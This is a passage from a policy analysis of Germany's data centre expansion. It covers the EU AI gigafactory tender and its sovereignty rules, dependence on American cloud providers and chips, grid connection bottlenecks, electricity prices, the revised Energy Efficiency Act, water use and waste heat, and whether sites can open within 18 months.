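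The gigafactory matters more for AI. Its 150 MW would be about a tenth of the additional AI capacity that Germany wants by 2030, and roughly as much as the country added in 2026. It would also give public users computing time, which private operators are not obliged to provide.

How much of this capacity would be additional depends on who wins. If Schwarz, for example, won with a site it was going to develop anyway, the EU's order might speed up construction and secure computing time for researchers and authorities, but Germany would gain few megawatts that it would not have had without the tender. A consortium that could not have financed its site without public customers would add the full 150 MW, but it would also be most at risk if other customers stayed away.

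## Whether the new capacity would reduce dependence on foreign technology

A new data centre adds to Germany's capacity whoever owns it, but it does not necessarily make the country less dependent on foreign companies and governments. There are four kinds of dependence:

- **Ownership:** who can sell the site, close it or choose its customers.
- **Law:** which governments can order the operator to hand over data or stop serving a customer.
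- **Software:** whose programs distribute the work among the machines and manage users and data.
- **Chips:** who designs and makes the processors, and who can stop deliveries.

| | Owner or lead company | Governments with power over the service | Cloud software | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telekom's site in Munich | German | Mainly Germany and the EU | Telekom's, partly with SAP | Nvidia |
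| Amazon's data centres around Frankfurt | American | Germany, the EU and the US | Amazon's | Amazon and Nvidia |
| Gigafactory, part used by public buyers | European | Host country and the EU | Partly foreign at first | Almost certainly American |
| Gigafactory, part rented by a US hyperscaler | European | Host country, the EU and the US | The hyperscaler's | Almost certainly American |

Dependence on foreign cloud providers is more urgent than dependence on foreign chipmakers, because customers can lose access the same day a provider ends its service. If a chipmaker stops delivering, the chips already installed keep running, and the operator has problems later, when it needs spare parts, software updates or the next generation of chips.

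### How a US court can reach data in Frankfurt

Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, Microsoft must hand over data it controls in response to a warrant, even if it stores the data abroad. Suppose a German machine builder keeps its emails and design files with Microsoft in a data centre near Frankfurt, and American prosecutors suspect the firm of breaking US sanctions. If an American judge grants them a warrant, they can serve it on Microsoft in the United States without asking a German court. The judge can also forbid Microsoft to tell the firm for a time.

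The law grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft kept in Dublin. American prosecutors demanded them in 2013, Microsoft refused, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that the older law did not apply to data stored abroad. Congress passed the new law in March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court.

Such orders conflict with EU data protection law, which normally recognises a foreign court's demand for personal data only if an international agreement covers it. Microsoft could object that complying would break European law, but an American court would rule on the objection. In June 2025 a legal director of Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without French consent.

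Customers can encrypt stored files and keep the key themselves. This is harder with AI, because the chips normally have to read the data to process them. Some newer chips can shield data during processing, but the customer then has to trust the chipmaker.

American sanctions can also interrupt a service. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email account after the US sanctioned him. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court.

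A European owner makes such interference much less likely but does not rule it out, because American courts can also give orders to foreign providers with close enough business ties to the United States. Telekom has a large American subsidiary, so US authorities may be able to compel it to comply, though less easily than Microsoft.

### Ownership, law and software in the gigafactory tender

To check that a consortium's lead company is under European control, EuroHPC JU adds up the stakes of all non-European owners. A German company in which three American funds each hold 20% therefore could not lead a bid. Foreign veto rights, or heavy financial or commercial dependence on a foreign company, can also disqualify a company from leading.

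This test applies to the lead company, while the company that runs the site needs only to be established in an EU country. As the specifications are worded, the German subsidiary of an American cloud provider could run a gigafactory under a European lead company. But the subsidiary would struggle to show that US law could not reach the site's core systems. Open Future's *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation* (2026) describes the underlying regulation as setting a "majority ownership" rule for consortia and excluding high-risk vendors, a term the EU has mainly used for Chinese suppliers such as Huawei.

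The legal conditions are stricter. Operators must keep data from a gigafactory's core systems, including logs and other technical records, in the EU and protect it from foreign authorities. Staff of the lead company or the site operator must run the critical systems from within the EU. The consortium may not subcontract core operations or data processing to companies established outside the EU.

The software conditions are weaker. EuroHPC scores bids on switching to European-controlled cloud and AI software by the fourth year, but does not require it. Public buyers might therefore not use this software until the last of their five years, which would begin in late 2032 for a site that opens in late 2028.

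Even then, the European software would probably run on top of CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Developers have written much of the world's AI code for CUDA, so switching to another chipmaker would remain costly even with a European cloud platform.

Hyperscalers that rent part of a gigafactory may be exempt from the sovereignty conditions. If Microsoft rented half the chips and used them to sell AI services to a German hospital, the hospital's data would be in a European-led gigafactory, but Microsoft would control the data and American prosecutors could demand it. The conditions set no limit on how much of a site hyperscalers may rent.

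In a March 2026 letter, the KI Bundesverband (2026) had asked EuroHPC to examine whether non-European hyperscalers would create structural dependencies, and to exclude consortia that these companies dominate or control. The test for the lead company meets part of the second request. It does not cover a hyperscaler that owns no shares in the site but provides most of its income.

#### How much sovereignty counts in the scoring

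Bidders get points for strengthening European technology and autonomy under a criterion called "EU added value", which makes up 6% of the final score. EuroHPC rejects any bid with fewer than 35 of the 60 points for this criterion, so valid bids can differ on it by at most 2.5 points out of 100 in the final score.

A consortium would lose the same 2.5 points if its price were 11% above the cheapest bid. If European chips raised the price of computing time by more than that, even a perfect mark for European added value could not make up for it. Other criteria also concern sovereignty, but they can favour foreign technology. For supply chain security, for instance, EuroHPC rewards letters of intent from major global technology companies, so a bidder can gain points by securing American chips.

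### Chips from America and the trade deal

EuroHPC lists scores for 11 AI chips, all from three American companies, Nvidia, AMD and Google. Bidders can propose other chips if they calculate the scores themselves. When the tender opened, Stan expected that the chips would still come from America, and the rules do not make another outcome likely.

According to the Commission's announcement, reproduced by the Spanish documentation centre CDE Almería, consortia may buy hardware from Europe or "likeminded countries", and part of the purchases "may be dedicated" to European start-ups and scale-ups. Neither this wording nor the tender's sovereignty conditions set a minimum share for them. Start-ups are more certain to benefit as users, because the public buyers can give them computing time.

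The Commission has also signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to give the consortia access to chips. It calls them a follow-up to the EU-US trade deal. When Commission president Ursula von der Leyen presented that deal in July 2025, she said American AI chips would power the gigafactories and help the US keep its technological edge, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025).

In the joint statement of August 2025, the EU said it intends to buy $40 billion worth of American AI chips and adopt security standards that prevent technology from leaking to "destinations of concern" (Bermingham, 2025, *EU to curb AI chip flows to China*). The seven gigafactories could account for much of this sum if they bought the €29 billion of equipment needed for the maximum public funding. The EU therefore intends to buy more American chips while presenting the gigafactories as a way to become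 more independent.

The think tank CEPA points out that the trade framework contains no binding mechanism to pay for or allocate the $40 billion of chips, and no guarantee that the US will supply them. The letters of intent are not orders and set no prices, quantities or delivery dates, as BTW Media notes. To open on time, a consortium will need a firm order with a chipmaker or server manufacturer.

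In January 2025 the outgoing US government published a rule that would have put limits on AI chip exports to 17 of the 27 EU member states. Poland and Portugal, which now support the gigafactory tender, were among the 17, while Germany would have had largely free access. The next government dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. A similar rule could stop a gigafactory from expanding even if a European company owned it and the EU had paid for its computing time.

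### European chips that exist or are planned

The German government wants some European-designed chips in the gigafactories, but EuroHPC's rules only encourage bidders to consider such chips for the second phase, if they are mature and competitive enough. The dates below come from the companies' own plans.

| Project | Purpose | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Rhea1, by SiPearl (France) | General-purpose processor for supercomputers, including JUPITER | Design finished in 2025, first samples planned for early 2026 |
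| Jotunn8, by VSORA (France) | Running finished AI models in data centres | Planned for 2026 |
| Titania, by Axelera AI (Netherlands) | Running finished AI models in data centres | Planned for about 2028 |
| ESMC factory in Dresden, led by the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC | Making chips mainly for cars and industry | Production planned for late 2027 |

None of these can replace Nvidia's best chips for training large models. Rhea1 could replace some of the ordinary processors that work alongside AI accelerators, but it is not an accelerator itself. The Dresden factory will use older production methods than current AI chips require. TSMC manufactures Rhea1 in Taiwan, as it does most of Nvidia's AI chips, so a European design can reduce dependence on American companies but not on Taiwan.

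The gigafactories' first phase will also come too early for most European chip designs. The sites have to open by the end of 2028, so their owners will probably order chips in 2027. Banks are unlikely to finance thousands of chips from a start-up that has never delivered on that scale.

The second phase offers European chips a better opportunity, particularly for inference. Running the finished models and services in EuroHPC's first orders does not require chips that can train large models. A consortium could use European chips for a few of these services and American ones for everything else. This would give a European designer its first large customer without making the whole site depend on that designer's chips.

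Public funding for European chips is small compared with what the gigafactories will spend on hardware. EuroHPC granted Axelera up to €61.6 million in 2025 to develop Titania, about 0.2% of the €29 billion for gigafactory equipment. A consortium has little reason to choose an untested chip unless someone compensates it for the risk, though ITPro reports hopes that the sites will stimulate European chip design. The Commission may offer more help. In June 2026 it presented a revised framework for the European Chips Act with new priorities for chip design, the most advanced chips and AI chips, according to SEMI Europe's *EU Policy Brief* (2026).

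### American data centres in Germany

American companies are behind many of Germany's new data centre projects, according to Euronews' *Deutschlands Rechenzentren* (2026). There is no reliable public figure for their share of the country's capacity. The largest investments they had announced by the end of 2025 include:

| Company | Announced | Investment | Period and location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | June 2024 | €8.8 billion | Until 2026, Frankfurt area |
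| Amazon | May 2024 | €7.8 billion | Until 2040, Brandenburg |
| Google | November 2025 | €5.5 billion | 2026 to 2029, mainly the Frankfurt area |
| Microsoft | February 2024 | €3.2 billion | Until the end of 2025, Frankfurt area and North Rhine-Westphalia |

If Amazon and Google spread their money evenly over these periods, they would spend about €4.8 billion in 2026, about a fifth of what Bitkom expects all operators to invest in German data centres that year. The comparison is rough because the companies' totals may include running costs, and Google's includes offices.

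Ownership statistics also understate the role of American companies, which rent large parts of data centres that belong to others. A data centre with a European owner counts as European even if Microsoft uses all of it. The statistics can also understate the role of European cloud companies, since these can rent space from American data centre operators.

Amazon's investment in Brandenburg is for a separate "European Sovereign Cloud", which the company says it runs with staff in the EU and independently of its other cloud regions. That independence would help if a connection to the United States failed. But Amazon still owns the service and develops its software, so some of the legal risk remains.

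Other providers are European-owned but use American software. Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, offers Microsoft's cloud services to public authorities. Its own staff run the services in German data centres, an arrangement that would make it harder for American authorities to obtain the data. But Delos still needs Microsoft's updates, and without them security flaws would accumulate.

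Germany's capacity targets cover all data centres in the country, so an Amazon data centre presumably counts as much as one from Telekom. Germany could meet both targets even if European companies held a smaller share of its capacity than in 2025.

#### The agreement with Nvidia

On 19 October 2026 two German ministries signed a letter of intent with Nvidia at an investment summit in Berlin. They want to develop AI models for robots and industrial plants together, according to ntv's *Bund kooperiert mit Nvidia bei Entwicklung von KI-Robotik* (2026). Chancellor Friedrich Merz urged companies at the summit to adopt AI, according to Stanciuc's *Germany signs AI partnership with Nvidia at Berlin investment summit* (2026).

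The partners want to mobilise between €100 million and €1 billion. Hintze points out in *Nvidia-Deal mit Bundesregierung* that it is unclear who will receive how much, who will own the models and which promises are binding. These details matter more for Germany's independence than the total. If German companies own the models and can run them on other makers' chips, they can keep using them even if relations with Nvidia or Washington deteriorate. But if the models work well only on Nvidia's hardware and software, German factories will depend on the company for their machines as well as their data centres.

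The agreement makes industrial sense because Germany has many machine builders with data and expertise that Nvidia lacks, and no German company makes AI chips comparable to Nvidia's. But the government is now working more closely with Nvidia, which European chip designers would have to compete with.

### Whether paying customers gain control

Open Future is worried about hyperscalers as anchor customers. Its broader criticism is, in effect, that the EU is securing demand for the gigafactories without ensuring that Europe controls how they are used. Bidders can use contracts with hyperscalers to show that a site is commercially viable.

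The criticism is fair about customers, but it understates the public buyers' influence over the sites. Although these buyers receive no shares, their supervisory body would have to approve any sale of a site to an American company during the contract.

That protection may end in 2033, when a framework contract signed in early 2027 would expire. Unless other rules extended the special conditions, the owners could then look for a foreign buyer. Germany could still use its general powers to examine and block foreign takeovers, but it would no longer have the influence of a large customer.

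The case for building with imported chips rests on other kinds of independence. BTW Media argues that a European site with American processors can improve legal control and keep services running, even though it does not make Europe independent in semiconductors. For a hospital or a ministry, this may be the most important benefit, because a US court would find it much harder to obtain their data from a European operator, and a foreign cloud provider could not switch off their service.

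Europeans would also gain skills. The tender requires that qualified staff in the EU run the critical systems, and people who have operated tens of thousands of Nvidia chips could apply much of what they learned to a European alternative. This benefit is greatest for cloud software and data centre operations, because staff would not learn to design or manufacture chips.

More bargaining power is the least convincing benefit. At their minimum size, the seven gigafactories would need about 83,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips in total, far fewer than either OpenAI or Meta wanted to have by the end of 2025. The consortia will also order separately, and the EU has already pledged to buy American chips. Europe's stronger bargaining position comes from the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and doesn't depend on the gigafactories.

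## Whether the electricity grid and environmental rules allow the expansion

Germany generates and imports enough electricity to supply many more data centres. The difficulty is getting 50 or 150 MW to a particular site, where the lines and transformers may have no spare capacity. Environmental rules are a smaller obstacle, and the government wants to relax several of them.

### Consumption until 2045

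In its July reply to Die Linke, the Bundesregierung gave the following figures, apart from Bitkom's for 2026:

| Year | Electricity used by data centres | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 21.3 TWh | Borderstep's calculation |
| 2026 | about 23 TWh | Bitkom |
| 2030 | 31 TWh | Expert report for the economics ministry |
| 2045 | 80 TWh | The same report |
| 2037 to 2045 | 78 to 116 TWh | Draft national grid plan |

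The forecast for 2030 is probably too low if Germany meets its own target. It comes from an expert report dated January 2025, over a year before the strategy. If connection capacity doubled and were used as heavily as today, data centres would need almost 43 TWh. They would still need about 39 TWh if the average energy overhead fell from 0.43 to 0.3 kilowatt-hours per kilowatt-hour of computing.

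The grid plan relies on the connection capacity that large consumers have registered for their projects. Some of these projects will never be built, so the 116 TWh figure is better read as what companies have requested than as a forecast.

The government points out that Germany's total electricity consumption has fallen in recent years despite the growth of data centres. This reasonably addresses fears of a national shortage, since even 43 TWh of data centre demand would be only about 8% of today's consumption, but developers still face a local shortage of grid capacity where the nearest substation is full.

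### How a data centre gets a connection

For a new site of 100 MW, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The developer asks the grid operator where capacity is available. Large data centres often connect to the high-voltage grid, and some of the largest connect where transformers link it to the transmission grid.
2. The developer applies for a specific location, stating how much power it needs and when.
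3. The operator calculates whether the lines and transformers could carry the extra load even if one of them failed.
4. The operator offers a connection point, a date and a price. If the grid is too weak, it refuses or names a date after the necessary reinforcement.
5. Both sides sign a contract, order equipment and obtain permits for any new line or substation.
6. After construction, the operator checks that the site meets the technical rules. The data centre then raises its consumption in stages.

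The fifth step can take years, because large transformers have long delivery times and a new line needs its own permit. Another company further up the grid may also be responsible for the reinforcement, and the local operator does not control that company's schedule.

Germany's data centre strategy, in the version printed by the Bundestag, warns that the power consumption of commercial data centres sometimes changes very quickly, for example when thousands of chips pause together during a training run. The government wants grid operators and the industry to agree on technical requirements, if possible for the whole EU. These rules may require batteries or other equipment to smooth the load, but without the rules, grid operators may be reluctant to connect many large sites close together.

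### Why requests exceed capacity

Battery developers have requested grid connections for more than 100 GW. Factories that replace gas with electricity and operators of large heat pumps for district heating also want connections.

The total overstates how much developers will build. A developer looking for one 50 MW site may apply at four substations, which adds 200 MW to the queue for a single project. Some companies apply only to find out how much capacity is available. The government therefore wants local grid operators to publish their free capacity, so companies can check without applying.

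Data centres already connected to the grid also leave nearly half of their connection capacity unused. Grid operators cannot simply reassign it, because the data centres have contracts for it and may need it once more customers move in.

### What the strategy and a new bill would change

The strategy's planned rules for reserving grid capacity would move serious projects up the queue without adding any capacity.

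Flexible connection agreements could do more in the short term, because they use capacity that is free most of the time. Suppose the grid can always supply 40 MW to a 100 MW site, and can supply the other 60 MW except during the 500 busiest hours of the year. The site might have to wait for a new transformer under an ordinary contract, but with a flexible one it could open now and lose at most 30,000 of the 876,000 megawatt-hours it would use in a year at full load, or 3.4%.

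An operator could pause a training run during those hours, but a hospital that relies on an AI service would need the service to keep running. According to the strategy, some companies want to fill such gaps with their own fossil-fuelled power stations. The government prefers on-site renewable power and long-term contracts with wind and solar farms, and has promised a dialogue between the two industries about them.

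A bill on grid connection procedures is also meant to keep the construction of new power plants in step with grid expansion. At a hearing of the Bundestag's economics committee on 7 October, experts strongly criticised the bill's "redispatch proviso" (Jeglinski, 2026, *Experten üben heftige Kritik am Redispatch-Vorbehalt*). Redispatch means that grid operators tell power plants to produce more or less when lines are overloaded. The proviso concerns the terms for new plants in areas where this happens. This dispute over wind and solar power could delay a reform that data centre developers have been waiting for.

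### Frankfurt and the alternatives

The Frankfurt area has more than a third of Germany's data centre capacity, or over 1 GW. Companies build there because it has one of the world's largest internet exchanges and many customers nearby. The computers in a full-sized gigafactory would need up to 15% as much power as all the area's existing data centres can draw.

Large new connections in Frankfurt are unlikely before the mid-2030s, according to a warning reported second-hand. Such a date would have to come from NRM Netzdienste Rhein-Main, the grid subsidiary of the municipal utility Mainova. NRM depends on the transmission operators to bring more power to the city. The date is less certain than the shortage, which the federal government also describes.

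Frankfurt's data centre capacity will keep growing even if the date is right, because companies that already have a connection contract can build and existing data centres can fill the capacity they hold. The warning matters most to a newcomer that needs 100 MW and has not reserved any.

Two former or declining coal regions offer better prospects. In the Rhineland mining area west of Cologne, where Microsoft has chosen sites, strong transmission lines lead to lignite power stations due to close by 2030. Brandenburg, the state around Berlin, has lignite plants in the south and sometimes generates more wind and solar power than the local grid can carry. A data centre near the wind farms could use electricity that would otherwise be wasted.

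Room is limited in both regions. A line that carried power out of a coal plant still needs new transformers to supply a data centre, and batteries and new gas plants compete for the same connection points. The regions' distance from Frankfurt matters little for training but more for services that need very short delays. Former mines also have fewer large heating networks nearby than big cities do, so even where a site has enough grid capacity, it may be harder to find a use for its waste heat.

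### Power prices

Electricity is the largest operating cost of a data centre, and the strategy acknowledges that companies build energy-intensive AI sites where power is cheap. The price consists of the electricity itself, grid charges, and taxes and levies. The table shows what a site drawing 100 MW around the clock would pay, based on rounded averages for 2025, the last full year.

| | Price per MWh | Cost per year |
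|---|---|---|
| Germany, wholesale | about €90 | €79 million |
| France, wholesale | about €60 | €53 million |
| Nordic countries, wholesale | about €40 | €35 million |
| United States, industrial customers, including delivery | about €75 | €66 million |

American industrial customers thus paid less for delivered electricity than German buyers paid for wholesale power alone. German data centres also pay grid charges and the full electricity tax, which would add about €18 million a year for this site. But national averages hide large differences. Power is far cheaper in northern Sweden than in Denmark, and American prices vary widely between states.

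Germany's disadvantage has probably grown in 2026. In June the German government (Bundesregierung) said in its *Umsetzungsstand der Europäischen Energieeffizienzrichtlinie in der Energieeffizienzgesetz-Novelle* (2026) that the crisis in the Middle East had so far affected Germany only through higher prices. Expensive gas tends to hurt Germany more because gas plants often set its electricity price, whereas France relies mainly on nuclear power and the Nordic countries on hydropower.

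Electricity prices matter much less for an AI gigafactory than for an ordinary data centre, as the €5 billion example showed. A late grid connection would cost the owners of that gigafactory far more than high electricity prices would, because they write off €1 billion a year whether or not the chips have power.

In addition to its existing subsidies, the government wants the Bundesnetzagentur to consider data centres when it redesigns grid charges. The main candidates for favourable treatment would be sites that can reduce their load at busy times or supply waste heat. This would reward the flexibility that makes new connections possible, but the agency sets the charges independently.

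### The revised Energy Efficiency Act

The Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 goes beyond EU law in its PUE limits and waste heat requirements. The government wants to cut the act back to what the EU requires, but would keep some of the stricter rules for data centres. The second column follows the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026).

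| | Act of 2023 | Government bill |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size covered | 300 kW connection | 500 kW of installed IT |
| PUE limit, opened before July 2026 | 1.5 from July 2027, 1.3 from July 2030 | 1.6 from July 2027, 1.4 from July 2030 |
| PUE limit, opened later | 1.2, within two years of opening | 1.2, within four years of opening |
| Waste heat, opened later | 10%, rising to 20% for sites that open from July 2028 | Same shares, within four years, with more exceptions |
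| Renewable electricity | 100% from 2027 | 100% from 2030 |
| Publication | Annual data for each site | Trade secrets exempt |

The extra time helps operators whose new sites fill slowly. The half-empty data centre described earlier, with a PUE of 1.35, would have four years to find enough customers.

The bill would change more in the waste heat rules than the required percentages. Operators are already exempt if, for example, a heating network turns down their offer of heat. Under the bill, they would also be exempt if a cost-benefit analysis showed that a connection was not technically and economically reasonable. A site connected to a heating network would comply even if the network took so little of its heat that the site missed the required share.

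The bill leaves the PUE limit for new sites at 1.2 and relaxes the one for older sites, although the government said in its July reply that a stricter PUE requirement would make the act more ambitious.

PUE is also an imperfect measure of efficiency, as Die Linke pointed out. If more efficient servers cut IT consumption from 10 to 8 MW in the full data centre from the earlier example, the whole site uses 2.2 MW less, but its PUE rises from 1.20 to 1.23, above the limit. The government plans no measures aimed only at the consumption of IT equipment, because it expects operators to save energy in their own interest.

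#### Disclosure

In August 2026 the economics ministry published the first register of data centres required by the act. According to *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt*, it lists 319 sites by name and another 166 anonymously. The article compares these numbers with an estimated 2,000 sites that it says have to report. The register is clearly incomplete, but the comparison overstates the gap, because the estimate includes sites from 100 kW and only those from 300 kW have to report.

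Under the bill, the ministry could publish data on individual sites only with the operator's consent. Otherwise it could release only anonymous totals, although researchers could still work with the data. The government defends the exemption for trade secrets on the grounds that the EU directive allows it. It has also added a duty for tenants to give data centre operators the information they need. This could make the reports more complete, so the public might learn more about the industry as a whole, though less about individual sites.

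#### EU law and the vote in parliament

Germany had until 10 October 2025 to write the EU's 2023 energy efficiency directive fully into national law. It missed the deadline, and on 21 November the Commission opened infringement proceedings, which could end in the European Court of Justice. The government therefore calls the bill especially urgent.

Germany could adopt the missing EU rules without loosening its own, so the proceedings explain the bill's urgency but not its relief for data centres. The case for the relief is economic. The government expects the whole bill to save companies of all kinds about €760 million a year, and BDEW's *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtline* (2026) welcomes equal conditions across Europe on behalf of the energy industry. However, the German Energy Agency's *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf des „Gesetzes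 zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie“*, which responds to an April draft, warns that looser rules and exceptions for waste heat could increase electricity consumption.

The Bundestag first debated the bill on the night of 24–25 September, Bitkom reports. The economics committee heard experts on 5 October and also had two opposition motions before it, listed in the Bundestag's *Anhörung zu Vorlagen zur Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026). Die Linke wanted to stop what it called the unplanned expansion of data centres. The Greens wanted especially efficient and sustainable sites to get grid connections first, according to the Bundestag's *Grüne verlangen Umsetzung der EU-Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026). Industry and environmental groups were as divided as ever going into the hearing, according to Oder's *Anhörung zum Energieeffizienzgesetz* (2026).

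In late October, observers expected a final vote in November. If the new law is not in force by 1 January 2027, the old deadline for renewable electricity will apply. Most operators could meet it by buying certificates, without switching anything off.

### Water, waste heat and the neighbours

The investigative newsroom CORRECTIV compared the 319 named sites in the register with places where authorities had restricted water use or asked people to save water in the summer of 2026. It found 109 of the sites, about a third, in 22 such regions (Kolb 2026, *Rechenzentren boomen*).

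The comparison shows where conflicts could arise, but not that data centres cause shortages. Many of the sites are in large cities such as Munich and Stuttgart, so one cannot tell whether data centres are unusually common in the 22 regions without knowing what share of Germans live there. Data centres also differ greatly in how much water they use, because some cooling systems evaporate water and others need hardly any.

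| Place | Named sites | Reported water use |
|---|---|---|
| Stuttgart | 13 | About 25 million litres a year at three sites |
| Munich | 16 | About 100 million litres in 2025 at one research computing centre |

The Munich centre uses about as much water as 2,200 people do at home. That is little for a city of 1.5 million but would be a lot for a village with one well, especially on hot days, when evaporative cooling needs the most water. Operators report these figures themselves, and some sites are missing. Kolb gives the example of a data centre in Aschheim, near Munich, which Equinix owns and is expanding.

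The evidence on waste heat is clearer. Sites in the register reuse just under 3% of their energy as heat, far below the 10% to 20% required of new sites. The research institute Fraunhofer ISI estimates that the planned exceptions would waste 80 TWh of heat worth €5.8 billion by 2045 (Jendrischik, 2026, *Abwärme Rechenzentren*). That averages about 4 TWh a year over almost two decades, and is separate from the 80 TWh of electricity that data centres may use in 2045 alone. The estimate values the heat at about 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, which a remote site with no customers for its heat could not earn.

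Older data centres release lukewarm air, and a heat pump has to raise its temperature before it can warm homes. Liquid-cooled AI chips can supply much hotter water, so the new sites are technically better suited to heating networks. But buildings need most of their heat in winter, while data centres produce it all year.

The government and industry had set out their positions before CORRECTIV published its findings in October. The government called Germany a leader in sustainable data centres and argued that EU emissions trading protects the country's climate targets. Emissions trading limits carbon dioxide from power stations, but it doesn't address water use or unused heat. In the strategy, the government argued that places with enough grid capacity sometimes have no suitable heating network. Bitkom wants rules that work in practice and apply across Europe.

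The strategy calls the municipality's support a decisive factor for new sites, and a council can decline to zone the land. A developer can give residents a reason to agree by offering cheap heat and publishing its water use. Looser national rules may save less time than operators hope if councils demand in negotiations what the law no longer requires.

### Whether a gigafactory can open within 18 months

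A consortium has up to 18 months from signing its contract to open the first phase. This is enough for a site that already has a building, a power connection and most of its permits. Telekom and its partners equipped an existing data centre in Munich in six months, but at 12 MW it was probably smaller than the first phase of any gigafactory will be.

A consortium starting with an empty field would probably miss the latest opening date. The German Datacenter Association reports that approval for backup generators alone often takes more than a year. Borderstep researcher Hintemann (2025) names grid capacity and lengthy planning and approval as two of the main challenges for further growth in the presentation *Rechenzentrumsmarkt Deutschland*. If a new high-voltage connection takes three years, a developer that applied when it signed in early 2027 would get power in 2030, over a year after that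 date.

| Situation when the contract is signed | Chance of opening within 18 months |
|---|---|
| Existing data centre with unused capacity | Good |
| Former industrial site with a connection, permits almost complete | Possible |
| Firm offer from the grid operator for 2028, no building permit | Doubtful |
| New site in Frankfurt without reserved capacity | Almost none |

The second phase is harder for the grid to supply. A site might open with 30 MW in 2028 and need 120 or 150 MW about a year later, so the consortium must secure the larger connection now, before it knows whether the EU will pay for the expansion. A flexible grid connection agreement could cover a delay of a year or two, but a customer that rents thousands of chips for training will want to know how often power limits will stop them.

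Environmental rules would take up less of the schedule. A gigafactory that opened after 1 July 2028 would have to plan to reuse 20% of its energy as heat. With 150 MW for computing and a PUE of 1.2, that would average 36 MW, enough to heat roughly 30,000 flats over a year. Few heating networks could take that much in summer. Under the bill, the owners would have until 2032 to reach this share and could apply for an exemption if no suitable network existed.

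The bill would also require companies to compare different ways of saving energy before investing more than €100 million, and permit authorities would have to check that they had done so. This requirement comes from the EU directive. It should mean some extra paperwork but little delay for a consortium that has already planned its cooling and heat supply.
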